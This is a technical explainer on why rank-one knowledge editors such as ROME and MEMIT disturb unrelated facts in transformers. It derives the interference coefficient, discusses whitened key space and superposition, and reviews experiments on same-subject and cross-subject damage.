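# Why editing one fact in a transformer disturbs unrelated knowledge

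## How a fact edit rewrites an MLP layer, and what counts as interference

Knowledge editing techniques change a single fact in a trained language model without retraining it. They usually alter a small part of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, with the aim of changing the answer to one question and no others. In practice, other answers change too. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) used an editor called ROME to make the small model GPT-2-medium place the Louvre in Rome. Afterwards, if the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the model also completed the unrelated sentence "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

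*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Two later editors build on it. MEMIT edits thousands of facts at once, and AlphaEdit projects the update away from protected directions, as described in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). All three are closed-form editors, meaning they compute the weight change with a least-squares formula. Most of the evidence on why unrelated facts change comes from these three. Other editors fine-tune a layer or train a second network to predict the weight change. They also disturb other facts, often more than closed-form editors do, but ROME's algebra does not describe their updates.

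### The layer as a store of keys and values

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. In each layer, attention gathers information from earlier tokens, an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately, and both add their output to the token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and it carries forward what earlier layers wrote. The model predicts the next word from the final vector at the last token of the prompt, so a change written at the token "Louvre" can affect the end of a sentence only if attention in a later layer brings it there.

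The MLP consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first widens the vector, typically to four times its size according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and the second, the down-projection W, returns it to its original size. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that the pair works as a memory in which each neuron in the wide middle has an input pattern that activates it (a key) and a vector that it adds to the output (a value).

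Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole vector entering the down-projection as one key k, and the whole vector coming out, v = Wk, as its value. On this view, the matrix maps many keys to many values at once, as in the linear associative memories that Kohonen and Anderson described in 1972, and no neuron holds a fact. Any change to the matrix can in principle change the values for all the keys.

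ROME's edit location comes from an experiment called causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name so that the model loses the fact, then restores parts of the original computation and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name raised that probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. ROME therefore takes its key at the last subject token. It uses the same layer for every fact in a given model, which is layer 18 in GPT-2 XL and, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), layer 6 by default in GPT-J.

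### The ROME update

Before it can edit the layer, ROME needs a key k and a target value v\*. To get the key, it runs the model on several short random texts that end in the subject's name and averages the activations, so that k represents the subject rather than one particular sentence. To get the target, it uses gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model predict the new object when substituted at the subject's last token. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "The Louvre is a" close to what it was. The edit residual, δ = v\* − Wk, is the difference between the target and the layer's current output.

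What remains is to change W so that k returns v\* while the values of all the other keys change as little as possible. Stack those preserved keys as the columns of a matrix K, and write C = KKᵀ for their key covariance (taken without subtracting the mean). If Δ is the change to W, the problem is:

minimise ‖ΔK‖² subject to Δk = δ

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives ΔC = Λkᵀ for some vector Λ, and hence Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, provided that C has an inverse. The constraint then fixes Λ as δ/(kᵀC⁻¹k), and the new matrix is:

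Ŵ = W + δ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Meng and colleagues start from a slightly different problem. They assume that training has made W the best least-squares fit to its stored pairs, and look for the best fit that also includes the new pair. This is a strong assumption about a trained network, but the formula does not depend on it, because minimising the change in whatever values the layer currently returns gives the same update.

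The edit adds a multiple of the vector δ to the layer's output. The row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines how large that multiple is for each incoming key, and the factor C⁻¹ turns the row away from directions in which the preserved keys have large components. Dividing by kᵀC⁻¹k scales the update so that the output for the edited key changes by exactly δ. Because the update has rank one, it shifts the outputs for all affected keys along the same line, by different amounts.

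A two-dimensional example shows the effect of C⁻¹. Suppose the preserved keys are a hundred copies of (1, 0) and a single (0, 1), so that C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and the edited key k is (1, 1). An update without the covariance, δkᵀ/(kᵀk), would add half of δ to the value of every preserved key. With the covariance, C⁻¹k = (0.01, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.01, so the update adds about 1 per cent of δ to the value of each common key and 99 per cent to that of the rare key. The summed squared change drops from 25.25‖δ‖² to 0.99‖δ‖², but nearly all of the remaining change falls on the rare key, because ROME minimises the total without limiting the change to any particular fact.

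### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, dropped the requirement that the new value be exact. MEMIT adds the squared errors on the new pairs to those on the old ones and minimises the sum. With the edited keys as the columns of K₁ and their residuals as the columns of R, the update is:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

For a single edit, MEMIT's update reduces to δ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ/(1 + kᵀC⁻¹k), a smaller version of ROME's update. In the two-component case, the edited key would receive only about half of δ. The covariance is multiplied by a weight λ, typically 15,000. A larger λ protects the preserved keys more but writes each new fact less completely. The MEMIT paper reports that with few edits, ROME's changes work better on rephrased prompts but have slightly lower specificity (the share of tested facts outside the edit that keep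 their original answer). It suggests that ROME's exact constraint is the likely reason.

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. Layer 3's update then targets a sixth of the distance to that state, layer 4's targets a fifth of the remaining distance, and so on until layer 8's update targets all that remains. After each update, MEMIT runs the model again and recomputes the keys, because a change at layer 3 alters the input to layer 4.

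### Three levels of interference

Suppose an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, and the Eiffel Tower is the bystander. The edit may change the value that the down-projection returns for the Eiffel Tower's key. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) defines interference as this change, which is δ multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the two landmarks' keys. Later layers process the altered value, and the model's next-word probabilities may shift. If another city becomes more probable than Paris, the answer changes.

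A disturbance can stop at any of these levels. Later layers may be insensitive to the direction in which the value moved. Or the output probabilities may shift considerably without changing the answer, as when "Paris" falls from 0.50 to 0.35 while "Rome" rises from 0.10 to 0.25.

It can also skip the first level, and the Obama example may be such a case. The prompt mentions the Louvre, so the down-projection returns the new Louvre value in full, as the edit requires, and attention can carry it to the end of the prompt. The model could then output "Rome" even if the layer returned its old value for every token of "Obama was born in". If overlapping keys caused the error, the values at the bystander's own key would be altered, but later layers could cause it without that change. Experiments that record only the final answer cannot distinguish these two causes.

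Most published figures measure interference by changes in the model's answers. CounterFact, the benchmark released with ROME, pairs each false fact with about ten prompts on neighbouring subjects. The score is the percentage of these prompts on which the model gives the correct object a higher probability than the newly inserted one. Meng and colleagues found that single ROME edits lowered this score from 78.1 to 75.4 per cent in GPT-2 XL and from 83.0 to 78.9 per cent in GPT-J. Making 10,000 MEMIT edits lowered GPT-J's score from 83.5 to 73.7 per cent. The unedited models already fail on about a fifth of the prompts, so these are net changes, and prompts that flip from wrong to right offset those that flip from right to wrong. The score also compares only the two objects, so it leaves out changes in the probability of any other word.

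Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added a measure of the whole distribution, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-word probabilities before and after the edit, and made the prompts harder by stating the edited fact first. These are their results for GPT-2 XL:

| Editor | Correct object ahead, plain prompt | Correct object ahead, edit stated first | Mean probability gap, edit stated first | KL divergence, edit stated first |
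|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.08 | – |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.0000095 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | −0.38 | 0.000033 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | −0.06 | 0.0000090 |

The unedited model also drops, from 0.78 to 0.52, so the added sentence misleads the model even without an edit. The fair comparison is therefore with the unedited model in the same column. On that measure, ROME's deficit grows from 2 points without the added sentence to 38 with it. The last column ranks the editors differently from the others. MEMIT shifts the overall distribution slightly less than fine-tuning does but loses more answers, presumably because more of its shift falls on the two words that decide the score.

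One edit barely changes a model's scores on general benchmarks. In *Navigating the Dual Facets*, Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA-2-7B on eight of them, and its average score was 32.7 before editing and 32.5 after one ROME edit. Under sequential editing, where each edit is applied to the already edited model, the average fell to 26.8 after 20 edits and 18.3 after 100. These drops are much easier to measure, but they combine the interference from one edit with the accumulated effects of many.

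### Which facts count as unrelated

A fact is unrelated to an edit if its truth does not depend on the edited fact, even if the two facts are closely similar. CounterFact tests neighbours that share the edited fact's relation and original object, such as other sights in Paris for an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location. Meng and colleagues chose these neighbours because they expected subjects with similar internal representations to be the most exposed. Random facts are a poorer test. Plain fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy only from 24.2 to 23.2 per cent on zsRE, a question-answering set that checks one random fact per edit, but it lowered the score on CounterFact's neighbours from 78.1 to 40.4.

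Interference covers only distortions of facts unrelated to the edit. Some related facts should change. After ROME moved Liberty Island to Scotland in GPT-2 XL, the model generated text that included Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings, which is a reasonable consequence of the edit. Failure to carry such consequences through is a separate problem, called a propagation failure. Papers often use "ripple effects" for both problems; *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), for instance, uses the phrase for distortions of both related and unrelated facts.

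Interference is judged against the model's answer before the edit, even if that answer was wrong. Before editing, GPT-2 XL described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. Meng and colleagues then edited the model to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine. With KE and MEND, two editing methods that rely on a trained second network, the model also began describing Millikan as a medical scientist. With ROME, it still described him as an astronomer, which counts as a success.

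### Where the damage can enter

The update adds a share of δ to the layer's output for any key that is not orthogonal to the input direction C⁻¹k, whatever fact that key belongs to. The matrix C should summarise the keys of everything worth preserving, but nobody has a list of those keys, so editors estimate C from sample text. If the sample under-represents some facts, the formula gives them too little protection.

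The search that produces the residual δ checks only the edited prompt and the description of the subject. Every leak grows in proportion to the length of δ. Its direction also matters, since a vector that pushes the output towards "Rome" for the Louvre may do the same when a fraction of it is added for another landmark. The later layers were trained alongside the original W, so they may respond to an unfamiliar vector far more strongly than its size would suggest. In MEMIT these effects compound, because the keys at layer 4 already include the effects of the edit at layer 3.

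### Three grades of test

A correlation is the weakest evidence for any of these explanations. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) edited facts in a memory module built differently from an ordinary MLP and measured the effect on other facts stored in the same part of the module. Leakage rose with the cosine similarity of the hidden states. About 5 per cent of the edit's effect reached facts with a cosine below 0.2, 21 per cent between 0.2 and 0.4, and 50 per cent between 0.4 and 0.6. Overlapping keys would produce this pattern, but shared output directions or a common response in later layers might too, because facts with similar hidden states tend to be alike in other respects.

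A prediction for individual facts is harder to satisfy. Before the edit, the experimenter computes how far each bystander fact will move, and afterwards checks the predictions one by one. With closed-form editors, the change in each value at the edited layer follows algebraically from the keys and δ, so confirming that change only checks the arithmetic. To test an explanation, the prediction has to be about probabilities or answers.

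The strongest test of a supposed cause is to remove it, keep the edit, and check whether the damage goes away. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* comes close with a second experiment. Restricting the edit to the most active of the memory's 320 rows, instead of changing all of them, left its success at 100 per cent, while the movement of neighbouring facts fell from 0.78–0.92 to 0.06–0.30. In that architecture, writing to so many rows causes much of the damage, whatever the role of cosine similarity. Keeping the edit intact may be harder in ordinary transformers. *One Mask to Rule Them All* argues that ROME and MEMIT edits work through the excess attention in the edited model that earlier work had blamed for damage to unrelated facts. If that is correct, suppressing the attention would undo the edit along with the damage, and researchers who measured only the damage would wrongly conclude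 that they had fixed the problem.

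## Overlapping keys: how one edit reaches other facts

To see how far a ROME edit moves another fact, let i be the edited fact and j a bystander with key kⱼ. Multiplying the update by the bystander's key gives the change in the bystander's value:

Δkⱼ = δ(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkⱼ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ) = p(i,j)δ, where p(i,j) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

Hu and colleagues derived this interference coefficient, the fraction of the edit residual that the layer also adds to the bystander's value. It equals 1 for the edited key. If the coefficient between the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower is 0.1, an edit to the Louvre moves the Eiffel Tower's value a tenth as far as the Louvre's, in the same direction. If the coefficient is negative, the Eiffel Tower's value moves in the opposite direction, and if it is above 1, that value moves further than the Louvre's.

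Two facts can disturb each other unequally. The coefficient's numerator is the same whichever fact is edited, but its denominator is the leverage of the edited key, h = kᵀC⁻¹k, so editing a fact with lower leverage produces larger coefficients. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Hu and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.98 from the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky to the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and 0.87 in the other direction.

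A single MEMIT edit moves both facts less than a ROME edit does, but the ratio of their shifts is still p(i,j). In a batch edit, each bystander fact shifts by a mixture of all the residuals.

Under sequential editing, the changes add up. After n edits, the bystander's value has moved by:

p(1,j)δ₁ + p(2,j)δ₂ + … + p(n,j)δₙ

Each δ here is the gap that remained after the previous edits. A fact edited early is exposed to interference from every later edit, so the oldest edits accumulate the most interference and the newest has none. Hu and colleagues conclude that interference accumulates linearly until the model fails. Linear accumulation requires the interference terms to point in similar directions, because terms with opposite signs or unrelated directions partly cancel.

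This algebra covers only the edited layer. The overlap explanation also requires that the edited model fail more often on facts with larger coefficients, which might not be true.

### Whitened space

Because C is symmetric, its inverse splits into two equal factors, C^(−½) times C^(−½). Give one factor to each key and write k̃ = C^(−½)k. The coefficient then becomes an ordinary dot product divided by a squared length:

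p(i,j) = (k̃ᵢ · k̃ⱼ) / ‖k̃ᵢ‖² = cos θ × ‖k̃ⱼ‖ / ‖k̃ᵢ‖

where θ is the angle between the transformed keys. The transformed space is called whitened space, after the statistical operation that gives a set of vectors the identity matrix as its covariance. Whitening shrinks the directions in which the preserved keys have large components and stretches those in which they have small ones. Two keys that resemble each other only in the way that nearly all keys do end up far apart, while a small peculiarity that they share counts for more.

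The difference between the two spaces is large in real models. Hu and colleagues compared the keys of 128 CounterFact facts in the last layer of Llama 3 8B. The angles between keys clustered around 90 degrees in whitened space but showed no such tendency in the raw space.

### Three keys in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has three keys, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their covariance is C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], with inverse ⅓[[2, −1], [−1, 2]]. To edit (1, 0), ROME computes C⁻¹k = (⅔, −⅓) and divides it by the leverage, ⅔. The resulting row is (1, −½), and its dot product with each key gives the share of δ that the key receives:

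| Key | Raw cosine with (1, 0) | Share of δ without the covariance | Share of δ with the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1 | ½ |

The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, yet an edit to one moves the other's value by half of δ. For the edited key (1, 0) to receive exactly δ, the row must have the form (1, x). The key (0, 1) then receives xδ and the key (1, 1) receives (1 + x)δ. ROME minimizes the sum x² + (1 + x)², which is smallest at x = −½. A simpler update with x = 0 would leave (0, 1) unchanged but move (1, 1) by the full δ, for a total squared change of ‖δ‖². ROME halves that total by moving both keys' values by half of δ, in opposite directions. In whitened space, the three keys have equal lengths, and (1, 0) lies at 60 degrees to (1, 1) and at 120 degrees to (0, 1). The cosines of these angles are the coefficients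 ½ and −½.

Raw cosine can also suggest interference where there is none. Removing (0, 1) from the set changes C to [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and the row for the same edit to (1, −1). The edit then adds nothing to the output for (1, 1), although the cosine between (1, 1) and the edited key is still 0.71. ROME can set x = −1 because there is no third fact to protect. This is no longer possible once a layer holds more keys than it has dimensions, which is also the usual explanation for why keys overlap.

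Even a cosine close to 1 does not guarantee a large coefficient. In a layer whose covariance C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, the keys (5, 0.5) and (5, −0.5) have a cosine of 0.98 but a coefficient of exactly zero. They share the common direction, which whitening shrinks tenfold, and differ in the rare one. Raw cosine is therefore the wrong measure of overlap for this family of editors. The exception is identical keys, which have a coefficient of 1 whatever C contains.

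### Facts that share a subject

ROME reads its key at the subject's name, which comes before the relation in most prompts. Two facts about the same subject therefore have nearly identical keys, while facts about different subjects usually do not. This makes the overlap explanation convenient to test, because the experimenter knows in advance which unedited facts have high coefficients.

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, ran the test on invented facts. They built graphs of 200 entities and 50 relations, gave every entity and relation five interchangeable one-token names, and wrote each fact as three tokens: subject, relation and object. One graph linked entities at random with uniform probability. The other followed a power law, so a few entities had many facts and most had few. Models with GPT-2's architecture and 6,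 12 or 24 layers trained on a fifth of the possible phrasings and answered at least 99 per cent of all of them correctly. Causal tracing pointed to the MLP in the first layer, so the researchers used ROME there to change the object of one fact at a time.

In this set-up, facts that use the same subject name have identical keys. The subject is the first token, so the key cannot contain information about the relation.

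| Graph and layers | Same subject: answer kept | Same relation: answer kept | Update magnitude, same subject | Update magnitude, same relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 6 | 57.2% | 99.96% | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| Random, 12 | 39.6% | 99.75% | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Random, 24 | 35.9% | 99.05% | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Power-law, 6 | 47.6% | 99.86% | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Power-law, 12 | 24.8% | 99.93% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Power-law, 24 | 16.5% | 99.80% | 5.9 | 4.7 |

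Almost all facts that shared only the relation with the edited fact survived, but facts that shared its subject often failed. The update magnitude (the length of the vector that the edit adds to the layer's output, averaged over each group of facts) was larger for the same-subject facts in all six models. So far, these results match what the overlap explanation predicts.

The sizes of the updates fit this explanation less well. In the 24-layer power-law model, facts with the same relation received an update 80 per cent as large as facts with the same subject (4.7 against 5.9), yet only 0.2 per cent of them lost their answers, compared with 83 per cent of the same-subject facts. Damage therefore does not simply grow with the amount of δ. There might be a sharp threshold in the later layers, or the update might include a component that is common to nearly every subject and that later layers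 do not use. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

Facts with identical keys also behaved differently. In the 24-layer random-graph model, the edit produced the new object on 99.7 per cent of the edited prompts but only 17.3 per cent of prompts that used another name for the same relation. The subject's key and the vector added to its value were the same in both cases, so the difference must have arisen after the edited layer.

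In the 12-layer random-graph model, the old answer stayed more probable than the new object for 89.8 per cent of same-subject facts, but it remained the model's output for only 39.6 per cent. About half of the same-subject facts therefore changed to an entity unrelated to the edit, rather than to the new object.

### Which edits do more damage, and which facts suffer

Takahashi and colleagues also compared the damage from an edit, measured as the drop in the model's accuracy, with the subject's degree, which is the number of links it has in the graph. The rank correlations at 6, 12 and 24 layers were 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94 in the power-law models, and 0.26, 0.32 and 0.33 in the random-graph models. Much of this correlation probably reflects the number of facts about each subject. If an edit mainly damages facts about its own subject, a subject with more facts has more that can be damaged, and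 the effect will be clearest where degrees vary most.

Edit intensity is how far the subject's hidden state moves at the edited layer. For the edited subject, this is essentially the length of the residual δ, the other factor in p(i,j)δ. Edit intensity correlated with damage at about 0.3 in all three random-graph models, 0.64 in the 6-layer power-law model and 0.71 in the 12-layer one. The 24-layer power-law model showed no significant correlation (−0.05, p = 0.23), although it lost the most same-subject facts.

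The remaining comparisons are between facts about the edited subject that lose their answers and those that keep them. The keys for all these facts overlap with the edited key to the same degree, so the coefficient cannot separate the two groups. Similarity between relations does so to some extent. In every model, the relation vectors of affected facts were closer to the edited relation's vector than those of unaffected facts were. The gap was largest at 0.59 against 0.49 (6 layers, random graph) and smallest at 0.54 against 0.51 (24 layers, power law). This suggests that editing someone's employer is more likely to disturb the model's answer about their job title than about their birthplace.

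The evidence on object density is weaker. Object density is how crowded the region around a fact's output vector is. The idea is that in a crowded region, a small push is enough to reach another answer. Affected facts had denser surroundings than unaffected ones in five of the six models, but most of the differences were tiny, such as 0.624 against 0.622. In the 6-layer random-graph model, affected facts had less dense surroundings (0.367 against 0.382). Only the 24-layer power-law model showed a clear gap, 0.477 against 0.402.

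Takahashi and colleagues define distortion as how far a fact's final hidden state moves, divided by how far the subject's state moves at the edited layer. Affected facts scored higher in every model, for instance 4.25 against 3.46 in the 24-layer random-graph model. But the calculation uses hidden states from after the edit, and a fact whose answer has changed will generally have a final state that moved further, so the measure partly reflects the damage it is supposed to explain. It does show that later layers amplify the same change more for some facts than for others.

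These models were small, each name was a single token, and ROME was the only editing method used. In an ordinary model, names span several tokens and the preceding context can alter the key, so the keys for facts about one subject overlap less completely.

### Two edits to one subject

An experiment on a full-sized model, GPT-J, provides similar evidence. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to make two edits, either to the same subject or to different ones. When the subject was the same, the cosine similarity of the two keys approached 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. This happened whether MEMIT applied the edits one after the other or together.

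When two exact edits with identical keys are made in sequence, the coefficient is 1, so the second edit adds its whole residual to the value the first one set. The first edit survives only if later layers can still recover its answer from the sum. If both edits are made in one batch, the layer must return a single value for two different targets, so least squares gives a compromise between them.

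To get enough facts per subject, Duan and colleagues built a benchmark with 4,503 subjects and an average of 4.9 facts for each, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. In longer sequences of edits, they varied whether the last edit had the same subject as the first. When it did, the first edit scored much lower with ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a refinement of MEMIT. This is stronger evidence than the cosine plot, because the number of edits stayed the same and only the subject of the last edit changed. Sharing a subject made little difference with fine-tuning, MEND and an editor that alters individual neurons, but these methods also edited less successfully to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

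Raw cosine is an acceptable measure here only because the keys are nearly the same vector. The comparison is also mostly between a group with cosines near 1 and a group with much lower cosines, so it shows little about the effect of moderate overlap. Two edits to the same subject also share a token as well as a key, so later layers must pick out two new answers from that token, which could cause problems by itself.

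In another part of the study, Duan and colleagues kept the total number of MEMIT edits fixed and raised the number per subject from one to three. The edits became less successful, but the score on neighbouring subjects did not change, so the extra damage was limited to the edited subjects.

### Facts with different subjects

Most complaints about unrelated damage concern other subjects, whose keys usually overlap much less with the edited subject's key. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports an average raw cosine near zero between the keys of different subjects, over 200 pairs in layers 15 and 17. The figure rose to around 0.5 for nearly identical products, such as different versions of the iPhone, in Qwen2.5-7B. In one such case, the model's output named Tesla as the company that released the iPhone 11 after an edit with a variant of MEMIT.

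*Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) measured similarity in whitened space, which suits these editors better. For each CounterFact subject, it collected the unrelated text prefixes whose keys were closest to the subject's, and many were closer than a baseline of random keys. One prefix related to Kobe had a key highly similar to Michael Jordan's. The paper infers that any edit to such a subject must affect the output for the unrelated prefixes. The edit does change their values at the edited layer, but it may not change the model's answer.

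Hu and colleagues list the pairs with the highest coefficients in the first layer of several models. In GPT-J, Mayakovsky and Bukovsky have a coefficient of 1.00, as do the French names Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud, and Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. The first 14 pairs on the list are all at 1.00, and the next is at 0.13. They take the high values as a sign that the facts are closely related, and expect that an edit that makes French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's.

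A simpler reason may be that the subjects in each of these pairs end alike, probably in the same token. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the input to its first MLP is the embedding of the current token alone. Two names with the same last token therefore have exactly the same key at that layer, whatever comes before it. GPT-2 runs attention first, and its coefficients for the same pairs of names are high but mostly below 1. ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J at layers 3 to 8, where the keys can include information from the rest of the name, so the list probably overstates the overlap at the layers they edit.

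In the same work, repeated ROME edits to GPT-J steadily reduced the model's confidence in unrelated facts until it forgot them. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overlap, but they did not check whether confidence fell first for the facts with the largest coefficients. The decline is consistent with their explanation, but also with any other cause that accumulates with each edit.

Two studies compare key similarity with measured damage. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* sorted edits to GPT-J into three equal groups by the average cosine between the edited key and the keys of facts that should stay the same. Across five editors, a higher cosine went with more lost facts. On average, 65 per cent of these facts were lost after a single edit. But the facts include others about the edited subject, such as a player's nationality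 after an edit to the player's team, so the trend may largely reflect shared subjects. How tightly the preserved keys clustered together predicted losses even more clearly than their closeness to the edited key did. The paper describes these patterns as correlational.

*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the similarity between two facts' hidden states predicts the effect of editing one on the other. The study used 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and a bystander for each of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3, and applied five editors, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. It measured similarity as the cosine between the hidden states at the last subject token, taken from the unedited model at the deepest layer that causal tracing had linked to factual recall. The rank correlation was 0.70 to 0.85 with the change in the bystander's log-probability, and 0.80 to 0.92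 with the shift in the whole set of output scores. For gradient similarity, an older predictor, it was only 0.31 to 0.69.

These correlations are high for a measure computed before the edit, but they are probably inflated. Baser and colleagues selected the pairs to cover a wide range of damage under AlphaEdit, which gives a higher correlation than drawing pairs at random, since most random pairs would show little damage. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. For AlphaEdit on Llama 3, the main results give a correlation of 0.88 with the shift in output scores, while a comparison of layers that supposedly uses the same pairs gives 0.65.

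Similar facts did not always suffer. After an edit that moved Denmark's capital to London in GPT-2 XL, the log-probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital changed by only 0.07, despite a similarity of 0.88. Baser and colleagues also count as minimal a change of 2.12 for the official language of the Dutch Republic after an edit to Italy's. If the logarithms are natural, that is about an eightfold change in probability. They describe similarity as an indicator of risk. Below a similarity of about 0.7, unedited facts hardly changed, and above it the damage rose sharply but varied a great deal from pair to pair.

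Facts about different subjects can also have high similarity. In one cluster of 1,149 facts in GPT-J, 87.9 per cent of the links with a similarity above 0.7 joined facts about different subjects. But the reported correlations do not separate these pairs from pairs with the same subject, which could make up much of the high-similarity range. The measure is also a cosine between hidden states, whereas ROME's formula uses keys and the matrix C. Similarity at a layer chosen only because it was one third of the way through the model predicted damage almost as well, so the measure may reflect a general resemblance between facts rather than the overlap in ROME's formula.

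None of these studies compares p(i,j) with the damage to individual facts. The comparison would take little compute, because the editor already computes C⁻¹k for the edited fact, and one dot product per bystander gives the coefficient. A fair test would leave out pairs with the same subject, multiply each coefficient by the length of δ, and measure the change in the bystander's answer on prompts that do not mention the edited subject. The coefficient would have to predict damage better than raw cosine does, and better than similarity at layers that the edit does not change.

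## Superposition as the reason keys overlap

Hu and colleagues trace the overlap between keys to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog", that a network represents as a direction in its activations. Interpretability researchers had speculated about superposition for some time, and the mathematical field of compressed sensing deals with a closely related problem. Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave what they believed to be the first unambiguous demonstration in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using small networks trained on synthetic data. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

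### Why overlapping features can pay off

A space of m dimensions can hold only m mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. The toy networks compress a list of feature strengths x into a shorter vector z = Ex, where each column of E is the direction of one feature. They then approximate x as ReLU(Eᵀz + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Elhage and colleagues formally define the representation as exhibiting superposition if EᵀE has no inverse, which is always the case when features outnumber dimensions.

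Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which a network has a single number to represent two independent features, each present with probability q. The network could store only one feature, for an expected squared error of q. Or it could store one as +1 and the other as −1. The ReLU decoder then recovers both correctly unless they occur together, in which case they cancel and it recovers neither, for an expected error of 2q². Sharing the number cuts the error from 0.05 to 0.005 if each feature is present 5 per cent of the time, but does not reduce it if each is present half the time.

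Trained networks show the same trade-off. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four as two opposed pairs, and at 90 per cent it kept all five in a pentagon.

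The gain from superposition depends on the ReLU, which removes small or negative interference. In the two-feature case, the best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The down-projection and the ROME update are both linear, so the update adds p(i,j)δ to a bystander's value however small p(i,j) is. Only later layers can filter out this added term, and training never exposed them to δ.

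### Three sources of overlap

A key is not a feature. Elhage and colleagues regard "cat" and "car" as features but cat+car as a mixture, and the key for the Louvre is presumably a mixture too, of things like museums, Paris and French spelling. Suppose key i contains feature a in the amount fₐ, key j contains it in the amount gₐ, and eₐ is the feature's direction. Then:

kᵢ · kⱼ = Σₐ fₐgₐ‖eₐ‖² + Σₐ≠ᵦ fₐgᵦ(eₐ · eᵦ)

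The terms in ‖eₐ‖² come from features that both subjects have, and they remain even if all feature directions are orthogonal. The terms in eₐ · eᵦ come from pairs of different features. They are zero if the directions are orthogonal, but superposition makes at least some of them nonzero.

Facts do share features. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Two prompts about different men's native languages activated the same two features, and the tokens those features promoted most strongly were nearly all names of languages. Neither feature was active on the subject's name, so neither would be part of a key that ROME reads there. At the last subject token, however, the relevant features for an edited fact and an unrelated one still overlapped. Their average Jaccard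 similarity (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one) was 0.16 in Qwen3-8B and 0.15 in Gemma2-2B. For comparison, two sets of ten features with three in common would score 0.18.

Keys also overlap because of shared tokens, such as the same ending on two names. One could call the token a shared feature, though it carries little information about the facts.

The interference coefficient cannot distinguish between these causes. Suppose the two axes in the earlier example, with keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), represent two orthogonal features, so that the third subject has both. There is no superposition, yet the coefficients are ½ and −½. Suppose instead that three features lie in the same plane at 120 degrees to one another, with one subject for each. These features are in superposition, C is 1.5 times the identity matrix, and every coefficient is −½. The two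 layers have the same matrix of coefficients apart from the signs.

### The argument and the measurements

The argument of Hu and colleagues has four premises:

1. An edit leaves another fact's value unchanged only if the interference coefficient between the two keys is zero.
2. A coefficient of zero means that the keys are orthogonal in whitened space.
3. In real models the keys are not orthogonal in whitened space, because the models store knowledge in superposition.
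4. Interference from successive edits accumulates until the model forgets.

They conclude that superposition is "the fundamental reason" lifelong (sequential) editing fails. They also say that lossless editing is possible if and only if there is no superposition.

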